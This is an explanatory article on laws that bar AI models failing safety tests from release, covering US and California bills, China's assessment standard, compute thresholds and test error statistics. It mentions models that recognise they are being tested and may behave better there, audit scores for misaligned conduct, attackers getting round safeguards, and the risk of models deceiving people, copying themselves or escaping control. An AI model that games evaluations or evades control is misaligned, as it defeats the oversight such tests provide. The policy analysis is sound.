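# Deployment prohibitions tied to failed safety tests in AI legislation

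## What a test-based deployment ban is

A test-based deployment ban is a law that forbids a company to release an AI model that fails a safety test. It is a type of deployment prohibition, a rule that makes releasing a model unlawful unless the model meets a stated safety condition. Other fields have similar rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which need a regulator's approval before they go ahead.

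The idea is newer in AI, and support for it has fluctuated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. California's legislature later passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

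As of early December 2026, no US federal statute contains a deployment prohibition. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, and Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described participation as voluntary. Practice seems to have become stricter since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The bill is one of three congressional proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

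### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. That definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for training computation instead. The Californian disclosure law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, if their training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the three congressional proposals, uses the same figure in its July text. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct. However, people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, whereas a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. The figure is therefore only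 a proxy for danger.

The developer is whoever trains the model or begins to train it, though some drafts define the term more broadly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also covers anyone who owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, so a company that modifies another company's model could have a developer's duties.

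Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. California's definition and the FRONTIER Act's both exclude access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Without that exception, sending a model to outside testers before release would probably count as deploying it. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition has no such exception. It covers any access "outside the custody of the developer", which, read literally, might include access by testers.

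A company can deploy a model in two main ways. It can run the model on its own computers and sell access as a service, which lets it add safeguards later or switch the model off. Or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then run or alter this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. An order to withdraw a model is therefore much more effective against a service than against weights that thousands of people have already copied.

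Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. A law that forbids only deployment in the ordinary sense still permits internal use, however badly the model did in testing. But some legislation does address it. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could suspend internal use and even further development.

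A safety test measures a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour, or the strength of its safeguards. A capability test might measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, while a behaviour test might check whether the model deceives its operators when deception would help it finish a task. To test safeguards, testers usually play the attacker and try to persuade or trick the model into giving help it should refuse. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require these attacks to match or exceed the techniques its sponsors expect in the real world, and would require testers to be as expert as sophisticated malicious actors.

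A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and proposals and found that all of them included a requirement or commitment to keep one. A framework usually contains thresholds, which the developer picks, for deciding when a capability has become dangerous.

Most American bills focus on catastrophic risk. The Californian law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer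 or user. Information that people could readily get elsewhere does not count. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition, whatever the total harm. European rules are broader and, according to CSIS, cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage.

### The five parts of a prohibition

Any rule that ties release to a test has to settle five matters:

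1. Coverage: which models, and whose, come under the rule.
2. The test: what the testers measure, and on what version of the model.
3. The pass mark: the result that separates passing from failing.
4. The decider: who declares that a model has passed or failed.
5. The consequence: what the law then forbids, and for how long.

Suppose a hypothetical company, Calder, has trained a model called Heron using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The law in Calder's country requires a test for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it covers Heron. A government laboratory recruits a hundred volunteers with no training in biology and gives them written problems that stand in for the difficult steps in making a dangerous pathogen. All of them may search the web, but only half may also use Heron. The group without Heron solves 20% of the problems, and the group with Heron solves 34%. Heron fails because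 the gain is fourteen percentage points and the law sets the threshold for failure at ten.

Calder objects that the laboratory tested Heron with its safeguards off. When Calder repeated the test on the version it means to sell, which refuses most questions about pathogens, the gain was only three points. Whether Heron passes depends on whether legislators set the pass mark for the bare model or for the product with its safeguards on. (Belfield would have regulators judge the model together with its "accompanying deployment mitigations", which favours Calder, at least until somebody finds a way round the refusals.) In this country the law specifies the bare model, and the head of a safety agency, who has the final word, declares a fail. Calder may now neither sell access to Heron nor publish its weights. Its engineers still use Heron every day, because the law does not cover internal deployment,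 and Calder may submit an altered version at any time.

Changing one part of the law changes the outcome. If the law had begun at 10²⁷ operations, nobody would have tested Heron. Heron would have passed if the pass mark had been fifteen points, or if the law had let Calder decide the result from its own experiment. If the law had banned only the publication of weights, Calder could have sold Heron as a service with the refusals switched on. We therefore learn little from hearing that a bill "bans unsafe models", because a rule can carry a severe penalty but cover almost nothing, or the reverse.

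### Three kinds of prohibition

Prohibitions differ most in who must act before a model can be released or blocked. They can be sorted by what happens on Heron's planned release date if the government does nothing.

Under a self-assessment rule, the law sets a condition for release, and the developer tests its own model and judges whether it meets that condition. Officials can fine or sue the developer afterwards if it judged badly or lied. SB 1047 was broadly of this type. It would have required risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, with outside auditors to check them, but the developer would still have initially decided whether a model was safe enough to release.

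Under an approval regime, or licensing, Heron cannot lawfully be released until a regulator permits it, so if the regulator doesn't respond, Heron stays unreleased. In Belfield's version, which he calls "release gate regulation", the regulator decides on the basis of independent tests. If these do not show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The MONITOR Act, the Senate bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, is an example of this approach.

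Under a blocking order, by contrast, Calder may release Heron when it chooses, and the model stays available unless the government stops it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The finding does not require a failed test. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment beforehand only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, and a temporary order does not require one.

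The choice of default matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose Heron's measured gain had been nine points, with a margin of error of six points either way, so that the true figure might be well below the pass mark or well above it. An approval regime like Belfield's would hold Heron back because nobody has shown that it is safe. Without proof that Heron is dangerous, a blocking order would probably not be issued either, since the Secretary would have to demonstrate that adequate evidence supported the order if Calder asked for a hearing under the FRONTIER Act. Under self-assessment, Calder would interpret its own ambiguous result, despite having the most to gain from the release.

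Legislators can also combine these approaches. The SAFE AI Act would pair federal safety requirements with an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### "Untested" and "failed"

A law can forbid the release of a model that nobody has tested or one that has failed a test. Public discussion tends to treat these bans as the same, though they require different procedures and apply to different models.

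The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing without banning systems that fail. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and oblige developers of advanced systems to take part, handing over code, training data and model weights on request. It would prohibit anyone from deploying a system without meeting those obligations, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in Biometric Update, describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before release, which is roughly right. But the bill sets no pass mark. After the tests, the developer receives a formal report on the risks and could release the model without breaking this law, however alarming the report. The ban would apply to a developer who refused to hand over the weights, even if the model was harmless.

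The bill makes the test compulsory but sets no pass mark. This is a sensible way to gather data, and the bill's stated purpose is to supply Congress with evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. The test can block dangerous models only indirectly, if the developer or Congress acts on the report.

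If a law forbids only the release of models that have failed a safety test, developers can still release untested models, which gives them a reason to avoid testing. To close this gap, legislators must also make the test compulsory or allow release only after a pass.

| Heron's position | Ban on untested models only | Ban on failed models only | Pass required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
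| Tested, clear fail | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tested, result unclear | Allowed | Allowed, unless the law counts doubt as failure | Forbidden |
| Tested, clear pass | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### The alternatives

Legislators who want safer models have four main alternatives to banning deployment of models that fail a safety test. They can use these alone, together, or alongside a ban.

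A disclosure law requires developers to publish or report their safety practices and test results but doesn't set a result they must reach. California's SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis calls "much narrower" than the vetoed SB 1047, is one example. A performance standard sets the outcome a product must achieve and lets the maker choose the method. It becomes a deployment prohibition if the law forbids the release of products that don't meet it. An audit requirement has an outside body, which American bills often call an independent verification organisation, check a developer's practices or models against stated criteria. Under liability, a developer may release a model but must pay for harm the model causes.

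## Which models are tested, for what, and what counts as failing

### Thresholds for computation and revenue

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Either threshold is useful only as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most computation.

By December 2026 that had become doubtful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this count covers all of training, including reinforcement learning. Replying in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov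 guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10²⁶ operations.

The effect of a compute threshold depends on whether a duty attaches to the company or to the model. Under California's definitions, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It then owes the state certain general duties, whatever the size of its other models. A deployment prohibition, by contrast, applies to each model separately. If the law requires tests only for models above the threshold, a company could release a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations without anyone testing it, even while the government was testing the company's larger model.

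Kaplan attributes the change to better algorithms. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of his post by the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. California's definition counts reinforcement learning but does not mention experiments or generating synthetic data, so a company could use a lot of computation for both and stay below the threshold.

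A fixed threshold will therefore miss some highly capable models and cover others that are not at the frontier. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model equal to Calder's Heron, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would need 10²⁶ a year later and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, well below the 10²⁶ threshold of a Californian-style law. Meanwhile, developers of notable models have multiplied their training computation by about 4.3 every year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That is a tenfold increase about every nineteen months. At that rate, models that nobody would call frontier models will eventually cross 10²⁶ too.

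Regulators would also have trouble checking a model's compute figure from outside the company. Epoch has no compute estimate for about half the models it lists as notable, and many of those are the newest leading models. A law with a compute threshold needs to require companies to report compute. Otherwise, it relies on them to say which of their models it covers.

The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company described 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported California's law, and that it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. He thinks the higher threshold had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules. He expects the lower one to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes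 its training is more efficient and more of its models now fall below 10²⁶. That expectation makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hobble competitors.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the best-funded laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says the threshold is about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models. Epoch's highest estimate, 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is consistent with that. But this comparison measures how far the threshold lies below the largest model, and gives little indication of how far it lies below the least computation that can produce a dangerous one. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the second gap is much smaller.

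Legislators can address the worry about small companies more directly with a revenue threshold. California applies its heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a federal proposal that uses the same $500 million figure. With such a rule, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not reach the start-ups that concern Sacks.

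Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford a test but a poor guide to which ones need it. A well-funded laboratory might have no customers yet, and a company that publishes its model weights for free might earn very little from a release that cannot be undone. Exempting such companies may be tolerable in a disclosure law, since the state loses some information. It is more serious in a prohibition, because an exempt company may release the model that the law exists to stop.

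A third approach is to select models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for computation. That suits a research report better than a statute, because capabilities often show only after training, and even then the choice of measure matters. Kaplan's example is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but scored only 137 on Anthropic's composite index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

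He adds that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on an index of useful capabilities, a company would have to make its product worse or lie. That argument favours a two-stage rule for laws as well, with a low compute threshold to decide who must report, then a quick, broad capability test to decide which models get the expensive examination. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement its law, still list which companies to cover among the choices the state has to make.

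### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Once a law covers a model, a bad result means something different in a test of capability, of behaviour and of safeguards.

Heron's trial with volunteers was a capability test. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar test, except that the novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack instead of answering written problems. In this kind of test, a high score is a bad result. But one would also expect a high score from a model that is good at biology, since much of the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen also helps someone make a vaccine.

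Anthropic runs automated audits that score each model for misaligned conduct, with lower scores better. According to 机器之心, Kaplan reported scores for four models that went through the same later stages of training: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. A legislator could use these scores to rank the models but not to set a pass mark, because nobody knows whether 2.67 is safe. Fable 5.2, which had the best score, also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

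A safeguard test measures the share of attacks that get through, which depends on the attackers' skill and how long they have.

A model can show a dangerous capability in testing and still be fit for release, because the risk also depends on its safeguards. According to the Forum's report, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable "in the absence of" sufficient safeguards. If a model shows one of these capabilities, the next question is whether its safeguards are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure more formally and calls for companies to set pairs of thresholds, one for a risk indicator and one for a control indicator. If the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they cannot, the company should pause development or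 deployment until they do.

In the Heron example, suppose the law's risk threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points among novices, and its control threshold requires that expert attackers get useful answers to no more than 1% of dangerous questions. Heron's gain is 14 points, so the control threshold applies. In the first round, the attackers get useful answers to 4% of the questions, so Calder may not release the model. Calder then adds a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The attackers' success rate falls to 0.5%, and Heron may go on sale, although its capability has not changed.

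This reasoning works for a model offered as a service, but it mostly fails for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals and the filter. It also fails if somebody steals the weights, which is why Stelling and colleagues count information security among the measures a developer must show, alongside the safeguards that users encounter. For an open release, the law therefore has to treat the result of testing the model's capabilities without safeguards as close to final.

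### Four ways to define failure

The statute still has to define how bad a test result must be to stop a release. The main options differ in what the testers must prove and who loses if they can't prove it.

| Definition of failure | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a fixed score | A standard test, a sampling method and scoring rules | The score may have little to do with harm, and tests go out of date |
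| The model adds too much risk to what is already available | A comparison with people who lack the model | The result depends on what counts as already available |
| The estimated probability of a stated harm is too high | A model of the whole path from user to harm | Several of the inputs are guesses |
| The developer's safety case does not convince the reviewer | A structured argument and the tests behind it | Much depends on the reviewer's judgement |

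A fixed score is the simplest standard to write and enforce. In xAI's risk management framework of August 2025, for example, the criterion for deployment is that the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Anyone with the same questions and scoring rules can check the result. But the score measures performance only on those questions, and a developer that knows them can train for them.

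Another problem with fixed scores on capability tests is that the tests become too easy as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that companies justify releases partly by pointing to an upper limit on the risk. A low score on a hard test provides such a limit, but a near-perfect score doesn't, because it shows only that the model can do what the test requires, and real attacks may require much more or entirely different skills. A model with a near-perfect score fails under a fixed-score rule. That may be cautious, but every strong model would eventually fail, including ones that pose little danger.

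The second definition compares the world with the model to the world without it. A model that only repeats information found in any library adds nothing, even if its answers look alarming. California's exclusion of readily available information reflects the same idea. To apply this definition, a regulator needs a control group, as in the Forum's experiment with novices, and has to decide what resources that group may use.

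That decision can determine whether a model passes. When the control group had only a search engine, Heron raised its users' success from 20% to 34%, a gain of 14 points, which exceeds the ten-point limit. But if a rival company has already released a model that brings novices to 30%, and the control group may use it, Heron adds only four points and passes. If five models were released in turn, each adding nine points to the one before, novices would go from solving 20% of the problems to solving 65%, although no model had reached the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

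A legislator can prevent the drift by freezing the baseline. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the test was whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. But if a dangerous capability is already available everywhere, prohibiting one more model from having it protects nobody, and the company that obeys the rule loses its market. I see no way to choose between the two baselines on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on whether the law is meant to limit each company's contribution to the risk or the total risk.

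The third definition directly limits what people care about, the risk of harm. The law names a harm and a maximum probability, and a model fails if its estimated risk is higher. Stelling and colleagues take this approach from older industries. They want each company to state its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept, and then derive its test thresholds from that.

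The estimate requires multiplying several uncertain numbers. For example, a law might forbid releasing a model that adds more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a biological attack with over fifty deaths. Analysts might estimate that 200 people a year would seek Heron's help with such an attack, that 5% of them would get past the safeguards, and that one in a thousand of those would then carry out an attack they could not otherwise have managed. Multiplying these numbers gives a 1-in-100 chance per year, ten times the limit. But if each input could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,700, well below the limit, to roughly 1 in 4.

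The novice experiment informs only the last of those three numbers, and only indirectly. Aviation and nuclear engineers can draw on decades of accidents and component failures, but some of the relevant AI accidents have never happened and might be irreversible if they did. The method does have the advantage of making its assumptions explicit, so Calder and the regulator can argue about the 200 or the 5% rather than whether Heron seems safe.

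The last definition shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses acceptable risk. The model fails if the reviewer is not persuaded. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that developers typically use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability and supports this with capability tests. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but claims that safeguards prevent harm, which calls for evidence from determined attempts to break them. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful and relies on behaviour tests.

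These arguments become harder to support as models improve. Inability is the easiest to demonstrate, but it is also the first that developers can no longer claim. Alignment is the hardest to demonstrate, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Fable 5.2 scored well but also showed high awareness of testing, so a reviewer might hesitate to rely on its score. A safety case lets the developer use all the available evidence, including evidence that nobody foresaw when the law passed, but it has no pass mark that a company can read before it spends money on training. Two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions on the same file, and a company that suspects a reviewer of bias will find the decision hard to challenge.

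In practice, laws will probably mix these approaches. A fixed score can decide which models need closer study, a comparison with novices can supply evidence for a probability, and a safety case can combine the evidence into one argument. The statute needs to specify which of them determines whether a model passes. Otherwise, if Heron meets the numerical limits but its safety case is weak, Calder won't know whether it may sell the model.

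### The thresholds companies set for themselves

A legislator who finds all four definitions too difficult might use the thresholds that companies have already written into their safety frameworks. This has an advantage because the company knows its own models and has publicly accepted the standard. But it works only if an outsider can tell whether the company has met the standard.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. The scores measure what the documents commit to, not how well the companies behave, and companies have since revised several of the frameworks. Written commitments are still the right thing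 to measure here, because a court enforcing a framework would have only the document to rely on.

The results are worst in the areas where clarity matters most for a prohibition. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks said that the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Measures against loss of control over a model were especially limited, and mostly described research still to be done.

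California already lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A deployment ban on the same basis would give developers a stronger incentive to keep their commitments vague, because a company that promised only to act "as appropriate" could hardly fail, unlike one that set a precise threshold. A company could also change its threshold as a difficult release approached. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

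The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act tries to close that gap with an outside check. Licensed independent verification organisations would audit whether a large developer follows its framework and whether the framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines that phrase, so the statute rather than the company would set the pass mark. But the pass mark applies to the framework, so a company could have an adequate framework and a model that still performs badly.

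### China's numerical pass mark

Of the rules in force, China's come closest to setting a numerical pass mark. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a safety assessment and registration from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. Providers apply through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and that office passes the application to the national office. Coverage depends on whether the public in mainland China can use the service. There is no compute threshold, so a small model that serves the public needs registration, while a very large one used only by a company's own staff does not.

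The content of the assessment comes from a technical document and the national standard that grew out of it. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the technical document, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (TC260-003), in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, under the same English title in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean either "safety" or "security", according to a translator's note in an English version from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

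The test works by sampling questions from banks that the provider must maintain. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions summarises the figures in the current standard, which match those of the 2024 document:

| Part of the assessment | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 categories of risk | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
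| Training data, automated check | 10% of the data | More than 98% compliant |

Reviewers also read 4,000 items of training data by hand, and the provider keeps a list of prohibited keywords that covers 17 of the risk categories and is updated weekly. The 2024 document required at least 2,000 questions in the main question bank. To prevent a model from passing by refusing everything, it also required providers to keep a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese culture and history. The model could refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 of these.

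The provider runs the test itself or hires an outside assessor, then submits the report with its application. Officials can refer to the same standard when they judge the service. Approval therefore rests on the developer's own testing, and the main safeguard against a company writing easy test questions is that the regulator can ask its own.

The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "T" in its title indicates, and its reference methods for assessment are in an appendix that SAMR labels informative. Registration gives the standard force, because a provider cannot lawfully open a service to the public without registering. A provider that falls short therefore has to correct the model or its filters and assess it again. If it launches anyway, or breaks the rules later, officials can order it to correct the problem and can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious.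 There is no fixed period of exclusion, and no order to destroy the model or stop using it internally.

Most of the questions concern prohibited content. The 31 categories fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography; discrimination; commercial misconduct; infringement of other people's rights, such as privacy; and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability. The 17 keyword categories are those in the first two groups. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at finding flaws in a power grid's software.

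The scoring also suits offensive content better than catastrophic risk. A service that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions still passes, and so does one that answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. A regulator can reasonably care about the average when the unwanted answers are rude or politically embarrassing, but refusing 285 questions does not offset giving one complete and workable method for making a pathogen. xAI sets the same limit, one in twenty, for answers to restricted queries, so the weakness is not unique to China.

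The general chapter of TC260-003 did tell providers to watch for graver dangers: models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test questions or pass rates to these warnings, and the current standard has no general chapter. China's registration test does not yet measure dangerous capabilities against thresholds set in advance. Qiao and colleagues, whose report for the World Internet Conference had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and several Chinese research institutes, recommended in November 2026 that developers do this before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

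## How often a safety test gives the wrong answer

A law's safety test will misclassify some models, however carefully the law defines failure. A false pass occurs when a dangerous model passes the test, so the public gets a model the law was supposed to stop. A false fail occurs when an acceptably safe model fails the test, so the company has to hold it back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators test 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the rest.

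| | Dangerous | Acceptably safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Pass the test | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 blocked models, about 30%, are dangerous, although the test classifies each kind of model correctly at least 80% of the time. This is because there are nineteen safe models for every dangerous one, so even a small error rate among the safe ones produces many false fails. If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would block 240, and two-thirds of those would be dangerous. About 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 5% of all the models tested.

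AI regulators mostly can't measure a safety test's error rates the way a hospital can measure those of a screening test, by following its patients. They seldom find out whether a model they blocked would have done any harm, and a released model that causes no disaster for two years may be safe or may have avoided one by chance. They also see far fewer than 1,000 frontier models. For these reasons, nobody can look up real figures to replace the 80% and the 10%.

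### Moving the pass mark

Regulators can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the same invented example, a lenient and a strict pass mark might give these results:

| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly failed | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25 | 19 | 25 |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 10 |
| Strict | 48 | 285 | 2 |

Moving from the lenient mark to the middle one catches 15 more dangerous models and wrongly fails 76 more safe ones, or about five safe models for each dangerous one. Moving from the middle mark to the strict one catches only eight more dangerous models and wrongly fails another 190 safe ones, or about 24 for each. This ratio tends to rise because the last dangerous models to be caught look most like safe ones. Which row is best depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the test doesn't measure.

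A more precise test reduces both errors. In the earlier example, Heron's measured gain of nine points had a margin of error of six points either way, and a larger trial would have narrowed that margin. But halving it would take about four times as many volunteers, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

### Failures too rare to see

For some dangers, even a very low failure rate is too high. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from Heron, and Heron refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures by setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure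 rate is below 0.3%.

If users then make a million attempts of the same kind, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the test has not ruled out 3,000. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. They would need only 300 for the control threshold in the Heron example, which allows useful answers to no more than 1% of dangerous questions. A legislator can therefore set a pass mark of 1% and expect human experts to test it, but the experts could not run enough trials to test a pass mark of one in a million.

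Even the 0.3% bound assumes that every trial and every later use is an independent draw from the same pool, which isn't true of real misuse. An attacker who meets a refusal rewords the request and tries again, and one who finds a method that works can repeat it and tell other people. Failures then come in clusters, often from a single weakness that none of the 1,000 trials touched. The trials may not be independent of one another either. If testers reach 1,000 by asking 20 questions 50 times each, and Heron nearly always responds to a given question in the same way, the test is closer to 20 trials than 1,000, and the bound is nearer 15% than 0.3%.

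### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much repeating a test can change the score. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It is not a safety test, but it separates what a model can do from what it does reliably, and a safety test needs to make the same distinction.

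The Google team wrote questions that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. They kept a question only if it was unambiguous and at least three of four people solved it without a calculator or the web. They then added three variants of each remaining question that changed names, order or layout but kept the same logic. Eighteen models answered every version six times, without tools.

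The researchers used the six answers to calculate the chance that a single answer is right, that at least one of four is right, and that all four are right. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%. Its chance of being right at least once in four tries is 100%, because only one of the six answers is wrong. Its chance of being right all four times is 33%, because only five of the fifteen ways to choose four answers from the six leave out the wrong one. The strictest score requires four right answers on each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all.

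| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

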